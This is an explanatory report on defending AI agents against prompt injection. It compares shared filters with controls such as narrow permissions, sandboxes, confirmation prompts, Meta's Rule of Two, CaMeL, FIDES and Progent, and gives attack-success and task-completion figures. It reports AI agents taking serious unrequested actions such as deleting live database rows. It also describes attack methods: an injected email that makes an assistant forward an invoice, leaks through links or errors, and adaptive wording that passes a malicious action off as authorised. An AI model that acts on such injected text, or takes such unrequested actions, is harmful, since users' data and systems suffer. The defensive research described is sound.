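The greatest benefit of a default is probably that it covers people who would never have configured a filter. This is an inference, but Anthropic's records support it. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off part of their protection, either by using the mode that skips permission checks or by telling the software to stop asking about shell commands.

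The default doesn't automatically apply to all users because Anthropic left existing preferences in place. Users who had chosen another mode got at most a one-time invitation to switch. Those who had turned off every check could decline and continue without any checks.

A shared filter also lets one fix protect everyone who uses it. Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak worked this way, and OpenAI lists rapid updates as an advantage of its own monitors over retraining a model. Anthropic tested updated safeguards in its browser agent with an automated attacker that made 100 attempts in each environment. On Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The original safeguards prevented only about one in twenty of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, so anyone relying on that default would have been wrong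 to assume it provided most of the protection.

An update that improves a filter overall can still make it miss some attacks it used to catch. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened auto mode's classifier. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic never received, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but every customer also got the new misses at the same time.

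The main objection to a shared filter is that an attacker can practise on it. The core of auto mode's instructions is the same for every user, and Claude Code prints the default rules on request. Organisations can add their own rules and list the services they trust, which an outsider may not know, but customers who keep the defaults all have the same rules.

Attackers who practise on a hosted service risk being caught. OpenAI says its monitors can catch people who test injections on its platform before they use them elsewhere, but it gives no figures for how often this happens. The vendor of a filter that anyone can download would have no chance to catch attackers this way.

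One miss can also affect every customer that shares a filter. Suppose 1,000 companies each run a different filter, every filter misses 10% of attacks, and the misses are unrelated. An attacker whose email gets past one company's filter would get it past about 100 of the others. If all 1,000 companies share a filter, the email would get through at every company. Copilot's customers were in roughly that position in the months before Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, although no attacker seems to have exploited it.

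Without a shared default, most of the 1,000 companies would probably have no filter, rather than one they had chosen carefully. The email would then reach all of their agents, and the attacker wouldn't need to refine it to get past a filter. On these assumptions, a shared default is worse than varied filters but better than what most developers would otherwise have. This ranking is an inference from how the services work, and it wasn't measured in any of the cases above.

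The ranking could also change if a default led people to give up other protections. Auto mode lets Claude work for hours without supervision, and Anthropic presents this as one of its main benefits. An agent that takes far more actions with nobody watching has more chances to do harm, even if each action is less likely to cause it.

### Whether defaults have reduced harm

None of the accounts above compares the harm from injections before and after a filter became the default. Anthropic's figures for its browser agent come closest, but they count successful attacks in a test, not people who lost data or money.

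Anthropic also examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the damage in each session. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

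These sessions took place before the default changed, so the users in auto mode had chosen it and may have differed from other users in experience or in the work they did. Anthropic also doesn't separate injections from the agent's own mistakes. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have had the higher rate of serious harm per session. There is no particular reason to think they did, but the published figures don't rule it out.

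Harm from injection may be too rare for most companies to measure. In November 2025, OpenAI said it hadn't yet seen attackers use prompt injection on a significant scale, and Google's later survey of web pages found mostly crude attempts. Suppose injections harm one session in 100,000 and a new default halves that rate. A company with a million sessions before the change and a million after would expect about ten harmful sessions before and five after, a drop that could easily be chance. With 100 million sessions in each period, it would expect about 1,000 and 500, and the effect would be clear.

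Only the largest vendors handle that much traffic. Anthropic is well placed to compare how the rate of harm changed across its plans over the same weeks, because it switched some to auto mode on August 14 and initially left others as they were. The two groups differ in other ways, though, and the count would miss an attack like EchoLeak, which leaves no visible sign, unless the vendor found it in its own records.

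## Controls that limit the damage when a filter misses

If a filter passes the fifth email and the model follows it, the outcome depends on what the assistant can do next. OpenAI, which doubts that input filters catch well-developed attacks, recommends building agents so that even successful manipulation does limited harm. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the company's software caps each customer's refunds, whether or not the worker believes them.

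A refund cap limits how much an agent can be tricked into refunding, even if nobody detects the deception. Several other controls can protect an agent in a similar way, but each also prevents some legitimate work.

### Narrow permissions

The simplest control is to leave out any tool the task doesn't need. To summarize the morning's mail, the assistant needs only the reading tool. Without the search and sending tools, it can't find or forward the invoice, even if the fifth email persuades it to try. But if the user then wants to reply to a message, they have to do it themselves or start a new task with more tools.

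Developers often grant more than this, because they connect an assistant to a mailbox once, with a credential that covers both reading and sending. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised. A developer can also restrict how the assistant uses a tool. If the sending tool accepted only addresses in the user's contacts, the assistant could still write to the accountant but not to the stranger. The same restriction would also prevent it from answering a new customer.

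### Blocked connections and sandboxes

An agent with no tool for sending data can still leak it through a link. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes fixed rules outside the model that limit which web addresses Gemini can open or pass information to. Google already scans incoming emails and web pages with classifiers, and it added the rules because "no detector catches every injection attempt". Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a similar check in Chrome that restricts any web address the model writes to known, public ones.

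ChatGPT has a more flexible version called Safe Url. It looks for cases where the assistant would send a third party information it learned in the conversation. OpenAI then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the assistant to find another way.

These rules could stop the fifth email if it told the assistant to put the invoice's details into a link. They wouldn't stop the assistant from forwarding the invoice by email, because forwarding uses the user's mail service, which the assistant has to be able to reach. They could also interfere with ordinary work, such as opening a private tracking link from a delivery company.

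A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts what a program can read, change and connect to. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* is mainly about coding agents, which run commands with the user's own permissions. It lists three mandatory controls:

- Block network connections to arbitrary sites.
- Block the agent from writing files outside its project folder.
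- Block it from changing configuration files anywhere, because some of these start programs outside the sandbox.

NVIDIA recommends that the operating system enforce these limits. Software that checks each tool call can't monitor what happens after an approved command starts another program, so an attacker can use a permitted tool to reach a forbidden one.

A sandbox would do little for the inbox example, because the developer has deliberately let the assistant's sending tool through. It could keep a malicious program away from the user's other files if the fifth email carried one and the assistant ran it. A sandbox limits a coding agent's useful work more noticeably, since the agent can't download a package from a new site until someone permits the connection.

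### Confirmation before consequential actions

The assistant could instead show the user the recipient and the attachment and ask for approval before it sends anything. A user who had asked only for a summary would probably refuse. This control doesn't rule out any particular kind of work, but someone has to be there to answer, so the assistant can't clear the inbox overnight.

Chrome's agent asks the user before it opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password. It also tries to ask before it makes a purchase or sends a message. Parker says Google is still working on the accuracy of such checks.

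People may also approve requests out of habit. NVIDIA warns that developers who face constant requests start to accept risky actions without reviewing them, and Microsoft's *Information-flow control* says that human approval scales poorly and makes people less vigilant. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, which is evidence for this.

NVIDIA nevertheless wants a new approval each time an agent needs to break its isolation, and considers one approval for many later actions inadequate. To keep these requests rare, it advises companies to let the agent work freely inside its project folder and to block access to the most sensitive files even if the user would approve it.

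### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's lethal trifecta into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change things or communicate externally.

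An agent that needs all three shouldn't act on its own. A person, or some other reliable check, has to supervise it.

Meta's main example is an email assistant much like the one in the inbox example. The table applies Meta's three options to the fifth email.

| Property given up | How the assistant changes | Effect on the fifth email | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It reads mail only from trusted senders | The email never reaches the model | Anything that starts with a message from someone new |
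| B | It has no access to real private data | The assistant has no invoice to send | Almost everything a user wants from an email assistant |
| C | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after approval | The assistant can't send the invoice to a stranger on its own | Unattended replies to new people |

Restricting an agent to messages from trusted senders works only if those senders write everything in their messages. If a trusted accountant forwards a stranger's email, the stranger's text arrives from a trusted address.

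An agent can also change which properties it has during a session. It could start by researching on the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. Meta acknowledges that some useful background jobs won't fit the rule, and that a design that follows it can still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it. The rule is a guideline, and Meta reports no measurements of how well it works.

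### How CaMeL separates planning from untrusted text

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system in which the model that plans the task never reads untrusted text. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal for an assistant with two models, in which one plans and uses tools, and the other reads untrusted text but has no tools.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

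1. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It doesn't show the email to the planning model.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter calls the second model, known as the quarantined model. That model reads the email, but it has no tools and must return its answer in the form of an email address.
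4. The interpreter attaches tags called capabilities to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. Bob's address inherits the tags of the email that contained it.
5. Before each tool call, a piece of code called a policy examines the call and its tags. It might allow the reminder if the user already trusts the address, and otherwise ask the user.

Willison's original proposal lacked the last two steps. An attacker could have made the quarantined model return a different address, and the program would have sent the message there.

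This design guarantees that injected text can't add a tool call to the program. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that injected text can still change a value the program uses. The policies exist to catch the harmful changes. In the inbox example, a program for a summary would read the five messages, summarise them and display the result. It would have no step that sends mail, so the program couldn't send the invoice anywhere, even if the fifth email completely misled the quarantined model.

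The summary could still be wrong, because CaMeL doesn't try to prevent attacks that only change text. The CaMeL paper also demonstrates two ways to leak data without a forbidden tool call, one of them by triggering an error. It says prompt injection isn't fully solved, partly because somebody has to write and maintain the policies and users may tire of approving exceptions.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

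*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks it was built to stop succeeded. CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task took about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

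Other tests, including AutoDojo, found a much larger drop in task completion. On a small set of newly generated cases in *The Devil is in the Context*, 2.5% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL and 7.5% against PromptArmor, but agents completed only 27.5% of tasks with CaMeL, compared with 90% with PromptArmor. Every rate in that comparison is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL may have stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor.

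CaMeL works poorly when the agent can't know what to do until it has read something. If a user says "deal with my mail", the right actions depend on what the messages say, but the planning model has to write its program before any of them have been opened. According to Li and colleagues, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need this kind of replanning, so the benchmark suits CaMeL well. Every task in AgentDyn needs it, and CaMeL completed none of them in the tests reported in *DRIFT* (2025), a paper that presents a rival defence.

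Some of the extra work is setup. The program has to process a tool's output before the planner has seen an example of it, so developers must first describe every tool's output format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, describes this as a modest, one-time job.

### Related designs in products

By 2026, several products had adopted ideas related to CaMeL, but not all of it. The closest is FIDES, which Microsoft added in May 2026 to Agent Framework, its software library for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes FIDES as experimental, and developers have to turn it on.

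FIDES labels each piece of content by whether it is trusted and how private it is. Anything the agent derives from several sources gets the strictest of their labels, and ordinary code checks the labels before each tool call. The agent can still choose each step as it goes, so it doesn't need a complete program at the start.

Microsoft illustrates this kind of label with the example of Alex, who asks an agent to handle unanswered mail. Priya has sent Alex some sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them, has also written. Once the agent has read both emails, its next message could draw on either, and only Alex is allowed to read both, so the agent can't reply to Marco without approval. The same check would stop the fifth email, because the stranger wasn't a recipient of the invoice. It would also work if the user had said "deal with my mail", unlike CaMeL's fixed program.

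The disadvantage is that an agent with five emails from five people in its context could then need approval to reply to any of them, even with a thank-you note. Microsoft acknowledges that combining labels this way can be overcautious. FIDES can also be too permissive, because it treats a tool that the developer forgets to label as trusted and public. If that tool reads the mail, FIDES treats the fifth email as safe.

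Microsoft also worked with GitHub to add experimental label checks to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent. The checks are off by default and cover only some tools.

Google says CaMeL partly inspired Chrome's User Alignment Critic, a second model that approves or rejects each action the main model proposes. Like the action classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, the critic evaluates actions without reading the untrusted text. However, it can't provide CaMeL's guarantee because it is a model.

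### Progent's changing permissions

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that gives an agent a new set of permissions for each task:

1. A model reads the user's request and writes rules for which tool calls to allow, including their arguments. For a summary of unread mail, it might allow only the reading tool.
2. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the call with the rules and blocks anything they don't allow.
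3. After each tool response, the model can propose new rules.
4. Another program, called an SMT solver, works out whether the new rules would permit anything that the old ones didn't. Progent applies the change automatically if they wouldn't, and otherwise requires approval.

The model that proposes new rules also reads the fifth email, so it might propose a rule that allows sending the invoice. The solver would identify this as an expansion, and the user could refuse. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval on AgentDojo, which should make it easier for users to consider each one. But if the user had said "deal with my mail", they would have to decide whether sending an invoice was part of that job.

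With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even with every expansion approved automatically. When a person reviewed the first set of rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Progent doesn't protect against injections that only distort the agent's answer.

### An adaptive test of Progent

Most of these results come from tests with fixed attacks, the same kind of test that made filters look stronger than they were. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues argued that defences based on controlling actions should also be tested against adaptive attackers. They surveyed seven such systems, including CaMeL, but tested only Progent.

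The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which also wrote Progent's rules. The experiment used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments, and the whole experiment was run three times. The adaptive attack tried to get the rule-writing model to permit the malicious action by describing it as a harmless step that someone had already authorised.

| Environment | Attack success: no defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under fixed attack: no defence | With Progent |
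|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The agent ignored the attacks in the workspace even without Progent, so those results lower every average but show nothing about Progent's security. Excluding the workspace, Progent reduces attack success from about 39% to 6%, and to 4% under the adaptive attack. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

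This test was much easier than the ones the filters faced. It used a single handwritten attack template that didn't adapt to failures, whereas Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 tries per case. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the template's innocent wording may also have made the agent less likely to obey, so the low figure may reflect a weak attack. They hadn't submitted the study to peer review, and their company is building security tools on the same principle. AutoDojo, which does adapt its attacks, offers some support for these controls, since the attack success rate against Progent on GPT-4o-mini barely changed.

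Narisetty and colleagues didn't test attacks that use only permitted actions. In one AutoDojo case, a bill contains the attacker's account number. A rule that allowed the payment wouldn't help unless it also specified the payee. CaMeL's tags would at least record that the account number came from an untrusted file.

### When a small model writes its own rules

CaMeL and Progent both enforce their decisions with ordinary code, but a model writes CaMeL's program and Progent's rules. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested how well this works with 15 open models, 13 of them with 12 billion parameters or fewer. Each model wrote its own program or rules, and the attack was AgentDojo's fixed "important message".

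| Defence | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tasks completed, no attack | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

When a model wrote poor rules for Progent, attacks got through, but when it wrote a poor program for CaMeL, the program usually didn't run, which was safe but left the task undone. This happened in 68% of runs with Granite-4.2-8B.

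Xu and colleagues designed CapLite so that code, not the model, decides whether to allow an action. The agent commits to a list of actions before it reads any tool response, and the code then allows an action only if its recipient, amount or destination appears in the user's request. The assistant could therefore forward the invoice to an address the user had typed, but would need the user's confirmation to send it to one it found in an email. The test counted requests for confirmation as failures, so CapLite might complete somewhat more tasks with a user present to answer them.

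### How layers combine

Google and OpenAI both use several of these controls together with filters and model training. Combining layers helps less when they miss the same attacks. Suppose the email assistant has an injection classifier, a model trained to resist injections, and a check on its actions, and each misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of attacks get through, or 1 in 1,000.

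If every injection that passes the filter also gets the model to follow it, the model's training adds no protection, and the share rises to 0.1 × 1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100. A polite email that looks like routine business might do both, and an adaptive attacker searches for such wording. But wording that passes the filter can also be less effective on the model. When AutoDojo optimized mainly for passing PIGuard, it produced injections too mild to influence the agent.

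Repeated attempts change the result as well. The table shows the chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent.

| Chance per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99.99% |

An attacker may well email a thousand different people. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, most of those people would be safe, but the attacker would still have a 63% chance of reaching at least one mailbox.

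This calculation doesn't apply to fixed controls, because their failures aren't random. If the assistant has no way to send mail, it can't forward the invoice, however many emails arrive. But if a rule blocks nine of ten ways to send data out, an attacker who knows about the tenth will use it, as EchoLeak showed, so the rule doesn't stop 90% of attacks. A developer who relies on such rules therefore has to check every way data can leave, including email, links, images and shared files.
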